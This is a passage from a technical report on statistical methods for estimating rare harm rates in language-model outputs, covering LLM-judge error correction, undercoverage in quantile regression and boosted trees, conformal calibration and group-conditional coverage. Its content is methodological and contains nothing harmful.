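Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below some limit $\theta_0$. They first estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels. They then convert the limit into the flagged rate that the judge would produce at that limit, $f_0 = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\theta_0$. The model passes if the judge's actual flagged rate is below

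$$f_0 - z\sqrt{\frac{f_0(1-f_0)}{n_J} + \theta_0^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled set. For a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, $z$ is 1.645. The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the flagged rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, respectively.

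When harm is rare, the last term dominates. Suppose the limit is 0.2%, the judge has the error rates from the example above, people have labelled 2,000 outputs, and the judge has labelled another 100,000. A model at the limit would have 1.18% of its outputs flagged, but because of the uncertainty, a model must have a flagged rate below about 0.8% to pass. A model that never produced anything harmful would have about 1% of its outputs flagged, so it would usually fail. It would pass if we counted only the human labels, because a model at the 0.2% limit would have less than a 2% chance of producing no harmful outputs among 2,000.

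The main illustration in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Even there, all the practical methods fell clearly short of what a developer could do with perfect knowledge of the judge's error rates, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap". They also found that prediction-powered inference, which uses a judge's labels without modelling its error rates, was often better at passing safe models. But they prefer their own test because it shows which of the judge's weaknesses is responsible for the problem.

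Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, choosing the values that make the human and judge labels most likely. They restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels, by default a 75% credible interval. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, their method's squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced squared error by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce.

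These tests used a very small classifier and an early open chatbot, Alpaca-7B, which presumably fail much more often than once in a thousand outputs. For rare harms, the plausible range for the true rate is too wide to help much. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20 of about 2,000 harmless outputs, so the 75% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.3%. If it flags 1.09% of the outputs being tested, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%.

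The theory in the same paper shows how quickly a judge loses its value as harm becomes rarer. Without any restriction on the error rates, and with a large sample, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n_M}\left(1 - \frac{n_J}{n_M + n_J}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $n_M$ is the number of human labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, so the judge can reduce the variance by at most a share $\rho^2$, however many outputs it labels. The table gives this maximum for the same judge, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

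| True rate of harm | Flagged outputs | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful | Largest possible reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.3% | 97% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% | 7% |

If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, adding 100,000 judge labels to 2,000 human labels would reduce the variance by 79%, even at a true rate of 0.1%. Nearly all of that benefit disappears when the error rates must be estimated from the same 2,000 human labels. The formulas assume large samples, so they are rough guides when only two of the 2,000 outputs are expected to be harmful.

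Both papers also treat the human labels as correct. If people wrongly label 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, a true rate of 0.1% looks like 0.2%, and correcting the judge cannot fix this. Estimating rare harms therefore requires a second person to check every output the first labels harmful. This takes little work because there are few such outputs.

The fitted quantile model in the constructed example needs none of these corrections because its labels are human ratings. They matter when a judge provides the labels. Both methods handle only yes-or-no labels, so a developer would have to correct the probability of reaching each severity threshold separately, using error rates measured for that threshold. The 0.99-quantile is the severity at which that probability falls to 1%. At that rate, a judge as good as the one in the table can still remove up to 42% of the variance, so its labels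 may be worth having. CVaR depends on rarer and more severe outputs, and a developer would gain more there by paying for additional human ratings.

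## Why fitted upper quantiles come out too low on new data

Even with perfect ratings and good classifiers, a fitted upper quantile tends to be too low for new outputs because it partly fits chance variation in severity. It is lower where the outputs used for fitting happened to be mild and higher where they happened to be severe, and new outputs don't have the same chance variation.

The simplest case has no classifier scores. Suppose a model estimates the 0.99-quantile from 20 constructed outputs by returning the largest of their severities. A new output from the same group is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 outputs, so it is the most severe with probability 1/21. On average, about 4.8% of new outputs will therefore exceed the estimate, instead of 1%, although none of the 20 fitting outputs did.

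### How much coverage a linear model loses

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated this loss of coverage for linear quantile regression with $d$ inputs and $n$ examples. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, that the inputs are normally distributed, and that the noise has a smooth density and doesn't depend on the inputs. The developer minimises the check loss without regularising the coefficients. The model therefore has the right form, and more examples than coefficients.

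Older theory keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, and coverage then approaches τ. Bai and colleagues let both grow while their ratio $d/n$ approaches a small constant κ. Coverage then approaches a value below τ:

$$\text{coverage} \approx \tau - \left(\tau - \tfrac12\right)\kappa.$$

With ten examples per input, κ is 0.1, and a model fitted at level 0.9 has a coverage of 0.86, so 14% of new outcomes exceed the estimate instead of 10%. At level 0.99 the formula gives a coverage of 0.941, so 5.9% of new outcomes exceed the estimate, nearly six times the intended 1%.

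The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the formula is a straight-line approximation for small κ. In simulations with 100 inputs, Bai and colleagues found it very accurate for almost every κ at level 0.8, but only for small κ at 0.9 and 0.95. They also give the full equations that the formula approximates. The table compares the formula with these equations at level 0.99, solved for normally distributed noise.

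| Examples per input | Coverage from the formula | Coverage from the full equations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.908 |

With ten examples per input, exceedances are about nine times as common as intended. This happens because the check loss is smallest when the fitted plane passes exactly through some of the examples, just as the median of an odd number of values is one of those values. A plane with 100 inputs and an intercept passes through about 101 examples. If there are 1,000 examples and the level is 0.99, about 100 examples lie exactly on the plane and practically none lie above it. According to the equations, about 92 of those 100 would have been above the plane if the developer had left them out of the fit. New examples are in the same position as the ones left out, so about 9.2% of them are exceedances.

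### Why the errors don't cancel

A plane with the wrong slopes is too low for some outputs and too high for others. In the upper tail, the underestimates reduce coverage more than the overestimates increase it. Suppose severities around each prediction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimated 0.99-quantile is 5 points too low for half of the outputs and 5 points too high for the other half. Severity then exceeds the estimate for 3.4% of outputs in the first half and 0.2% in the second. The overall rate is 1.8% instead of the intended 1%, even though the errors in the estimates average to zero.

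This happens because the density of outcomes falls as severity rises, so lowering the estimate by 5 points leaves out more outputs than raising it by 5 points would add. Bai and colleagues prove that any small error in the coefficients lowers coverage by at least a constant times the squared size of the error. The proof applies to quantile levels above 3/4 and assumes inputs that are symmetric around zero, noise with a single symmetric peak, and a known intercept. It holds however the developer estimated the coefficients. Their squared error is typically proportional to $d/n$, which is why that ratio appears in the formula.

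The intercept is different, because an error in it moves every estimate in the same direction. For normal noise the fitted intercept is too low, but Bai and colleagues show that there are other noise distributions for which it is too high. Write $z$ for the τ-quantile of the noise, $\phi(z)$ for its density there and $\phi'(z)$ for the slope of the density. To first order, the two effects on coverage are

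$$\text{coefficients: } \frac{\tau(1-\tau)\,\phi'(z)}{2\,\phi(z)^2}\,\kappa, \qquad \text{intercept: } -\frac{\tau(1-\tau)\,\phi'(z)}{2\,\phi(z)^2}\,\kappa - \left(\tau-\tfrac12\right)\kappa.$$

The terms with $\phi$ cancel when we add the two effects, so the formula is the same for every smooth noise distribution. In the example with level 0.9 and κ = 0.1, if the noise is normal, about 3.3 of the 4 lost percentage points come from the coefficients and 0.7 from the intercept.

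### Neural networks and models that fit every example

Bai and colleagues also fitted linear models and small neural networks to six public datasets, using 80% of the rows for fitting and the rest for testing. The networks had two hidden layers of either 64 or 512 units each. In a third version, also with 512 units per layer, the hidden layers kept their random starting values and only the last layer was trained. The table shows the test coverage at level 0.9 for four of the datasets, averaged over eight runs.

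| Dataset | Inputs | Fitting examples | Linear | 64 wide | 512 wide | 512 wide, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in communities | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Medical expenditure | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |

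The wide network has the lowest coverage in every row, and its coverage is still too low with 12,628 examples. On the crime data, its coverage at level 0.95 was 74.4%, so about five times as many values as intended exceeded the fitted quantile. At level 0.9 it was under four times as many, so the relative error was larger at the higher level.

The last column shows that applying the linear formula by counting parameters can be misleading. The last layer has 512 weights, about a third of the number of examples in the crime data, so the formula would predict a coverage of about 77%, but the network reached almost 88%. The 512 hidden units respond to only 100 inputs, so they overlap heavily, and training may also have stopped well before the exact minimum of the loss. Either would restrain the fit in a way the theorem doesn't account for.

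In the extreme case, a model has more parameters ($d$) than examples ($n$) and can fit every example exactly. Bai and colleagues show that gradient descent on the check loss then leads a linear model to the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. (The formal statement has the condition on $d$ and $n$ reversed, but the proof requires $d > n$.) If the noise is symmetric, the coverage of this solution is close to 0.5 whatever level the developer asked for, so a new outcome is about as likely to be above the prediction as below it. The level only determines how the loss weighs errors above and below the prediction, so it has no effect when there are no errors.

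Severity ratings would behave a little differently because most of them are 0. Suppose 10% of constructed outputs have a positive severity, the scores don't help predict which ones, and a model gives each new output the severity of the most similar output used for fitting. A new output with positive severity is an exceedance whenever its neighbour has severity 0, which happens 90% of the time, and about half of the time when its neighbour's severity is also positive. About 9.5% of new outputs would therefore be exceedances, which is much better than 50% but still far above 1%.

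### Raising the level

*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) illustrates the problem with 300 simulated examples and a target level of 0.9, meaning that 10% of outcomes should exceed the estimate. Coverage was right with one input and visibly biased with 15 or 30. With 90 inputs, more than 20% of outcomes exceeded the estimate. The paper proposes three corrections.

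The simplest is to fit the model at a higher level than the target. If a model fitted at level $a$ has a coverage of $a - (a - \tfrac12)\kappa$, setting this equal to τ and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{\tau - \kappa/2}{1-\kappa}.$$

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues credit this method to Bai and colleagues but print the denominator as 1 − κ/2. The printed denominator is almost certainly a misprint, because it gives 0.895, which is below the 0.9 target and would make the undercoverage slightly worse.

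At τ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the formula gives a level of 1.044, which is impossible because levels can't exceed 1. The approximation suggests that raising the level can work only if κ is at most 0.02, or at least 50 examples per input. With normal noise, the full equations require about 100 examples per input to reach a coverage of 0.99, even at a level just below 1. With fewer examples, the fitted plane already lies on or above all the data, so raising the level further doesn't move it. For a target of 0.9, the same equations put the limit at κ = 0.11. This agrees well with the simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, where adjusting the level restored coverage for κ up to 0.1 and failed beyond that.

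Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out coverage instead of the formula. They fit the model without one example, check whether that example exceeds its estimate, and repeat this for every example. To go beyond κ = 0.1, they also add a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. They considered keeping the level fixed and using only the penalty, but this usually required a penalty so large that the coefficients became less accurate.

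The paper's main technical contribution is a way to avoid fitting the model $n$ times, which would be slow. In linear quantile regression, each example has a dual variable between τ − 1 and τ that measures how hard the example pulls the plane upwards. For an example above or below the plane, it equals the negative gradient used in boosting. For an example exactly on the plane, it can take any value in that range. Gibbs and colleagues prove that an example would exceed the estimate fitted without it exactly when its dual variable is positive, so one fit is enough to check all $n$ examples. The proof requires outcomes without ties. Severity ratings have ties, but adding a tiny amount of random noise would remove them.

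### Adding a constant or adding the new output

The second correction adds a constant to every estimate. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, choose the constant using data held out of the fit. Gibbs and colleagues instead use all the data for fitting. They replace the intercept with a fixed constant, refit the coefficients, and choose the constant by leave-one-out coverage. Their method also fails when there are many inputs. From κ = 0.3 upwards, the chosen constant was almost always the largest allowed, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and coverage was still too low because the coefficients adjusted to offset it. A ridge penalty solves this problem too.

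The third correction includes the new output in the fit. In full conformal inference, the developer adds the new output to the data with a guessed severity, refits the model, and checks whether the guess is at or below its fitted value. The estimate is the largest guess that passes. The model then overfits to the new output as much as to the others, so coverage is at least τ without any assumption about the noise, but with many inputs it can be well above τ. An earlier method by the same researchers corrected this with a random cut-off on the new output's dual variable. With 40 inputs and 200 examples, the average estimate varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the random draw, which would be hard to defend to anyone who has to use it. The new method instead fixes the cut-off at the τ-quantile of the dual variables in the original fit.

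In simulations with 200 examples and a target of 0.9, all three corrections brought coverage close to the target regardless of the number of inputs. Gibbs and colleagues also tested them on real data, using 400 examples of crime rates in communities and 200 examples of how often people shared news articles. They estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles and checked whether 90% of new outcomes fell between them. Ordinary quantile regression fell clearly short of 90% as the number of inputs grew, while all the corrected methods reached it.

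Adjusting the level or the constant gave the narrowest intervals, up to half the width of those from the randomised method. The fixed cut-off gave wider intervals but was better at keeping exceedances unrelated to the inputs. This matters for harm because coverage can be correct overall even when estimates for one group, such as outputs about weapons, are much too low. The fixed cut-off also takes the most computation of the three, because it requires extra fitting for every new output. The operator of a service that scores millions of outputs would probably prefer to adjust the level.

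### The constructed example with a linear model

With five scores and 6,000 fitting outputs, κ is 0.0008. A linear model fitted at level 0.99 would have coverage of 0.9896, so the 2,000 test outputs would contain 20.8 expected exceedances instead of 20. The adjusted level is 0.9904. The difference is too small to detect, and a developer can ignore it.

Adding inputs raises the expected number of exceedances. Adding the squares of the five scores and the product of every pair gives 20 inputs and about 23 expected exceedances. Adding fifty text statistics to the five scores instead gives about 29. A developer might also include an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. With 768 such numbers, κ is 0.128, and the full equations give about 230 exceedances among the 2,000 test outputs. These counts indicate only the scale of the problem, because the severity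 ratings violate the theorem's assumptions, especially the assumption of a smooth density.

### Overfitting in boosted trees

For boosted trees, the risk of overfitting depends on the number of trees, their depth and the size of their leaves more than on the number of scores. Even a single score can be split at hundreds of places, and each additional tree can split it again.

Small leaves cause undercoverage even if the developer fixes the groups before seeing any severities. A leaf with $m$ outputs returns the severity with rank $\lceil \tau m \rceil$, so if there are no ties, a new output in that leaf exceeds the estimate with probability $(m + 1 - \lceil \tau m \rceil)/(m+1)$. The table gives this probability for $\tau = 0.99$.

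| Outputs in the leaf | Rank of the severity returned | Share of new outputs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 297 | 1.3% |
| 750 | 743 | 1.1% |

The tree makes the problem worse because it uses the severities to choose the groups. Some splits reflect a real pattern, but others reflect only chance and make the estimate too high in one leaf and too low in the other. In the upper tail, these errors don't cancel. Many rounds of deep trees repeat this until the model nearly reproduces the individual ratings. Boosted class probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 in a similar way.

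There is little direct evidence on boosted quantile models. *Prediction Intervals for Gradient Boosting Regression*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, simulates 1,000 points with one input and skewed noise, and fits models of the 5th and 95th percentiles to 750 of them. Each model has 150 trees with a depth of only 2, and its settings are chosen by cross-validation on the check loss. The interval between the two percentiles should contain 90% of the points. It contained 90.3% of the fitting points but only 79.6% of the 250 test points (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 84.4%).

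With one input and 750 examples, the linear formula would predict almost no loss of coverage, so the trees caused a shortfall that can't be predicted from the number of inputs. The setting chosen for the 95th percentile allowed leaves with as few as five points. If a five-point leaf were fixed in advance, a new point would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding its largest value. But scikit-learn reports only the coverage of the whole interval, so part of the shortfall may come from points below the fitted 5th percentile. The result also comes from a single simulated dataset.

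Undercoverage is a common risk with boosted quantile models, but whether it occurs depends on the data and the settings. *Light Gradient Boosting Machine as a Regression Method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships* (2021) used the boosting program LightGBM to produce 95% intervals for the biological activity of chemical compounds in 30 datasets. Coverage was good for most of them. It was better than that of quantile regression forests, a version of random forests, but not as good as that of BART, a Bayesian tree method.

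No theorem in this literature gives the size or even the direction of the coverage error for boosted trees. Bai and colleagues leave non-linear quantile regression to future work. Gibbs and colleagues prove that their corrections reach the target, but only for a linear model with normally distributed inputs. The tests on real data also go no higher than the 0.95-quantile. A developer who wants the 0.99-quantile of severity has to measure the error directly.

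The five-fold cross-validation that chooses the number of rounds can do this too. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2021) uses cross-validation to choose the depth of the trees as well, for a related method. In the constructed example, cross-validation gives each of the 6,000 fitting outputs an estimate from a model that wasn't fitted to it. The developer can then count exceedances as well as compute the check loss, which changes very little when coverage is wrong at this level. If the estimates were right, there would be about 60 exceedances, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a count of 95 would be clear evidence of overfitting. The count tends to be slightly pessimistic because each model is fitted to only 4,800 outputs, but it becomes optimistic if the developer tries dozens of settings and keeps the one with the best count.

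If the count is too high, the developer should first use fewer or shallower trees and larger leaves. Raising the level also lowers the count, but it raises estimates that were already too high along with those that were too low. As in the linear case, raising the level also stops having any effect beyond a certain point. A leaf with 300 outputs returns its largest residual at any level above 299/300, or about 0.997.

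## Calibrating the estimate on held-out data

If a fitted upper quantile is too low on new outputs, a developer can correct it using rated outputs that were not used in the fit. The constructed example sets aside 2,000 calibration outputs for this. The usual correction guarantees the right coverage on average over all outputs, but coverage for a particular type of harm can still be far too low.

### Three meanings of calibration

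An estimate is calibrated when its actual coverage matches its stated level. Overall calibration means that 99% of all new outputs have a severity at or below their estimate. Calibration within groups means that this holds separately in each group the developer has named, such as outputs about weapons or outputs in French. Calibration for every score pattern means that it holds among outputs with exactly the same five scores, whatever those scores are. With $\hat q(x)$ for the estimate and $G$ for a group, the three conditions are

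$$P\bigl(Y \le \hat q(X)\bigr) \ge \tau, \qquad P\bigl(Y \le \hat q(X) \mid X \in G\bigr) \ge \tau, \qquad P\bigl(Y \le \hat q(x) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge \tau.$$

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 test outputs in the constructed example are about weapons, and that exceedances fall as follows.

| Outputs | Number | Exceedances | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About weapons | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| All others | 1,900 | 10 | 99.5% |
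| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |

Overall coverage is exactly right, but ten of the 100 answers about weapons are more severe than their estimates. Coverage can be even lower for particular score patterns. If all ten are among the 20 weapons answers that the weapons classifier scored low, coverage for those 20 is only 50%.

The smaller a group is, the further its coverage can fall below the overall rate. When overall coverage is 99%, a group that makes up 5% of outputs can have coverage as low as 80%, and a group that makes up less than 1% can have none.

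### Adding a constant to every estimate

The simplest correction comes from *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, which adjusts a lower and an upper quantile together or separately. For an upper quantile alone, it works like this:

1. Fit the quantile model on the 6,000 fitting outputs.
2. For each of the $n$ = 2,000 calibration outputs, subtract the estimate from the actual severity to get a residual.
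3. Sort the residuals and take the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)\tau \rceil$. Here that is 2,001 × 0.99 = 1,980.99, rounded up to 1,981.
4. Add this residual to the estimate for every new output.

If the 1,981st smallest residual is 6, an estimate of 40 becomes 46. If it is −3, the model's estimates were too high, and the 40 becomes 37.

If nothing distinguishes a new output from the 2,000 calibration outputs, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 2,001 when ranked together with theirs. Its severity is at or below the adjusted estimate if the rank is 1,981 or lower, which gives a coverage probability of 1,981/2,001, or just over 99%. Ties can only raise this probability.

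Even a model that ignores all five scores would get 99% coverage after the adjustment, so the guarantee doesn't show whether the estimates are useful.

At level 0.99, the method needs at least 99 calibration outputs. With 99, the rank is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the constant is the largest residual, and a new output has a 1% chance of a larger one. With 98, that chance is 1/99, which is above 1%, so even the largest residual is too small. The rank still rounds up to 99, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the 99th smallest of 98 residuals as infinity. On a scale that stops at 100, the estimate would be 100 for every output.

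*Conformalized Quantile Regression* reports tests on 11 public datasets, with intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Neural networks trained on the check loss covered 88.5% on average without the conformal adjustment and 90.1% with it. Quantile regression forests covered 92.6% without it and 90.3% with it, and their intervals became 37% shorter. Part of that reduction came from choosing the fitted quantile levels by cross-validation. On two datasets of Facebook comments, the adjusted forests still covered too many outcomes because many residuals were tied. Severity ratings could cause the same problem, since most are 0 and a model with few trees gives many outputs the same estimate.

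A developer may fit the model at any quantile level without losing the guarantee. This is useful at 0.99, where boosting has very few outputs above the quantile to learn from. The developer could instead fit the model at 0.95, which leaves five times as many outputs in the tail, and use the calibration step to raise the estimates to 99% coverage. The disadvantage is that calibration adds the same constant to every estimate, although the gap between the two quantiles may be zero for harmless outputs and 40 points for answers about weapons.

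Gibbs and colleagues' leave-one-out corrections don't require held-out data, but their proofs cover only linear models, so held-out data is the safer choice for boosted trees.

### What exchangeability requires

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration outputs and the new output would not change the probability of what we observe. Random samples from the same traffic satisfy this condition. The test outputs in the constructed example satisfy it because the developer split the 10,000 outputs at random, but next month's outputs may not if the traffic changes.

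Several ordinary decisions break the condition. If people rated only the outputs that a classifier flagged, the calibration set doesn't represent unflagged outputs. If the developer used the calibration outputs to choose the number of trees, their residuals are too small. If many outputs come from the same conversations, the developer has to assign each conversation as a whole to either the fitting set or the calibration set. Updating the language model, a base classifier or the rating guidelines also makes the old residuals unreliable.

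The disguised poison recipes from the earlier example, which had severity 80 but low scores, show how large the error can be. If they grow to 2% of the low-scoring outputs, they make up about 1.7% of all traffic. Their estimates are near 0, so with a constant of 6, every one of them would be an exceedance. These exceedances alone would bring overall coverage below 98.4%, even though the calibration was done correctly on the old data.

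### Why no method can guarantee every score pattern

If a method guarantees coverage for every score pattern without any assumption about the data, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every pattern, except patterns that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Barber and colleagues restate this result from Vovk (2012) and from Lei and Wasserman (2014).

On a scale from 0 to 100, the corresponding result is that the method must return 100 almost all the time. Take a pattern of five scores, recorded to many decimals, that doesn't occur in the data. Outputs with scores extremely close to this pattern might all have severity 100, and the data can't rule this out because such outputs would be so rare that the sample would probably contain none. A method that guarantees 99% coverage even in that case has to return 100 for this pattern at least 99% of the time. It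 has to do the same if those outputs are harmless, because the data would look the same.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, so estimating one of these easier quantities instead of an upper quantile doesn't help. If severity changes smoothly with the scores, coverage at each pattern can approach the target as the data grow, but nobody can verify that assumption from the ratings alone.

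The developer could also round the scores, because the result does not apply to patterns that recur. Recording each score only as low or high gives 32 possible patterns. But at level 0.99, each pattern needs 99 calibration outputs of its own, so 2,000 outputs are enough for at most 20 patterns.

Barber and colleagues also examined the weaker goal of 99% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of outputs. One way to reach it is to calibrate to 99.95% coverage overall, because if at most 0.05% of all outputs are exceedances, then at most 1% of any such group can be. With 2,000 calibration outputs, this means adding the largest residual instead of the 1,981st smallest, so a single badly underestimated output determines the constant. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can give substantially shorter intervals on average. Getting substantially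 shorter intervals therefore requires naming the groups in advance.

### Coverage within named groups

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can calculate a separate constant for each one. Overlapping groups are harder, because an output in French about weapons belongs to both the French group and the weapons group. Barber and colleagues calibrate each group separately and use the most conservative constant among the groups that an output belongs to, which tends to make coverage too high.

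Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, give a more precise method, BatchGCP. It adds a constant $a_g$ for every group $g$ that an output belongs to:

$$\hat q_{\text{new}}(x) = \hat q(x) + \sum_{g \,:\, x \in g} a_g.$$

The method chooses all the constants together by minimising the check loss on the calibration outputs. Raising $a_g$ slightly raises the estimate for every output in group $g$ and changes the expected loss at a rate of

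$$P(X \in g)\,\bigl(\text{coverage in } g - \tau\bigr).$$

At the minimum this rate is zero, so coverage in the group equals τ. This holds for all groups at once, including overlapping ones.

Jung and colleagues tested BatchGCP on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups and noise that differed between groups. They used 15,000 calibration examples and a target coverage of 0.9. BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 0.9 in every group. Using a single constant for all examples gave too little coverage in noisy groups and too much in less noisy ones, and the most conservative constant gave too much in nearly every group. The results were similar for incomes in census data from the ten largest US states, with groups defined by race and sex.

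They also propose BatchMVP, which aims for correct coverage at each value of the estimate within each group. For example, among outputs about weapons with an estimate of 40, 99% should have a severity of 40 or less. The algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and value where coverage is furthest off, giving more weight to common combinations, and shifts the estimates there. In the simulation it stopped after about 46 rounds on average, and coverage in a group was sometimes off by as much as one percentage point. An error of that size is tolerable when the target is 90%, but when the target is 99% it could double the number of outputs whose severity exceeds the estimate.

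BatchMVP's guarantee also requires that outcomes not be concentrated on a few values. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) cites this condition as a drawback of this family of methods. Severity ratings with many zeros violate it. Jung and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise, but the theorem requires more data when the developer adds less noise. With 20 groups, their worst-case theorem requires more than 10¹⁸ calibration examples even when outcomes are evenly spread and the tolerance is a loose 0.01 on their measure of squared coverage error, so the case for BatchMVP rests on its experiments.

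If the 100 weapons outputs in the constructed example were in the calibration set, only one would be expected to exceed its estimate. Minimising the check loss could set their constant at the second-largest residual, and a new weapons output would then exceed its estimate 2% of the time. Separate conformal calibration would use the largest residual, lowering the rate to 1%. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version of BatchGCP that includes the new output in the fit and then adds a conformal adjustment.

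All these methods also require knowing an output's groups before anyone rates it. Language and product are known in advance, but the type of harm often isn't. A topic classifier can supply it, but the guarantee for weapons then applies to the outputs that the classifier labels as weapons. If it labels a disguised weapon recipe as cooking, that output falls in the cooking group instead.

### Adjusting the level instead of the severity

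Adding 6 points to every estimate treats harmless and dangerous outputs alike. *LOCUS* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the quantile level instead. For each input, it predicts the whole distribution of a model's loss, such as the error in a predicted house price. For harm ratings, the loss can be the severity.

For each calibration output, the method finds the level at which the actual severity falls in the predicted distribution. If an output has severity 40 and the model predicted a 97% chance of severity 40 or less, the level is 0.97. If the predictions were right, about 99% of these levels would be at or below 0.99. Suppose the 1,981st smallest level is 0.996. The developer then uses the model's 0.996-quantile for every new output, and the rank argument again guarantees 99% coverage overall.

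The two corrections can give quite different estimates. Suppose the model's 0.99- and 0.996-quantiles are 2 and 3 for a cooking answer, and 50 and 68 for an answer about weapons. Raising the level from 0.99 to 0.996 gives 3 and 68, while adding 6 to the 0.99-quantiles gives 8 and 56. Adjusting the level seems more sensible for harm, provided the model predicts the shape of the tail reasonably well. That is hard when only about 24 of the 6,000 fitting outputs are above the 0.996-quantile.

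The calibrated estimate can also be used to decide which outputs need review. An operator sets a limit, such as severity 50, and accepts every output with an estimate of 50 or less. Any accepted output with a severity above 50 must also be above its own estimate, so at most 1% of all outputs can be both accepted and above the limit. Because the 1% is a share of all outputs, an operator who accepts only a tenth of them could find that up to 10% of the accepted outputs are above the limit. Barreto and colleagues expect the share among accepted outputs to be close to the target when there is enough data, and offer a stricter version that needs an additional labelled set.

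Barreto and colleagues tested LOCUS on 13 regression datasets, using the calibrated 0.9-quantile of the loss. In the main comparison, they chose a limit that about 30% of losses exceeded, then let every method accept about 70% of cases. On the dataset with the largest gain, 8.8% of the cases accepted by the best version of LOCUS had losses above the limit, compared with 23.0% when cases were ranked by the estimated variance of the outcome and 34.8% with a detector of unusual inputs. They describe the improvement as substantial on every dataset, but on the *star* dataset the four versions of LOCUS scored between 28.6% and 29.3%, against 29.0% and 29.1% for the two alternatives. None of the datasets concerned harm, and results for the 0.9-quantile are weak evidence of how the method would perform at the 0.99-quantile.

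### Bounds that hold with 95% confidence

The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one, which may contain unusually few large residuals. If residuals have no ties, the true coverage after adding the 1,981st smallest of 2,000 residuals follows a beta distribution with a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. For 95% of calibration sets, coverage is between about 98.5% and 99.4%. With the minimum of 99 calibration outputs, the exceedance rate is above 3% for one calibration set in twenty.

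A developer who wants more certainty can use an order statistic, which is a value chosen by its rank in a sorted sample. Suppose people rate the severity of $n$ randomly chosen outputs. The largest severity is below the true 0.99-quantile only if all $n$ severities are, which has a probability of at most $0.99^n$. This bound first drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so the largest of 299 randomly sampled severities is at or above the 0.99-quantile with at least 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. The same confidence for the 0.999-quantile requires 2,995 outputs.

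With more ratings, the developer can use a lower rank, which makes the bound less cautious. The last column below gives the average level of the chosen severity when there are no ties.

| Rated outputs | 95% upper bound for the 0.99-quantile | Average level of that severity |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | none below the top of the scale | – |
| 299 | largest severity | 0.9967 |
| 473 | second-largest | 0.9958 |
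| 913 | fifth-largest | 0.9945 |
| 2,000 | 13th-largest | 0.9935 |

The same calculation works for residuals. Adding the 1,988th smallest of the 2,000 residuals to each estimate, instead of the 1,981st, gives at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. The two residuals are only seven ranks apart, but residuals in the tail can be widely spaced, so the estimates could rise by much more than a point.

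Snell and colleagues' Quantile Risk Control framework uses order statistics to bound many quantiles of a predictor's loss, and these bounds also give a bound on CVaR. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the framework to the prompts that developers write for language models. The method calculates a bound for each candidate prompt from its distribution of losses on a validation set, and keeps only prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit.

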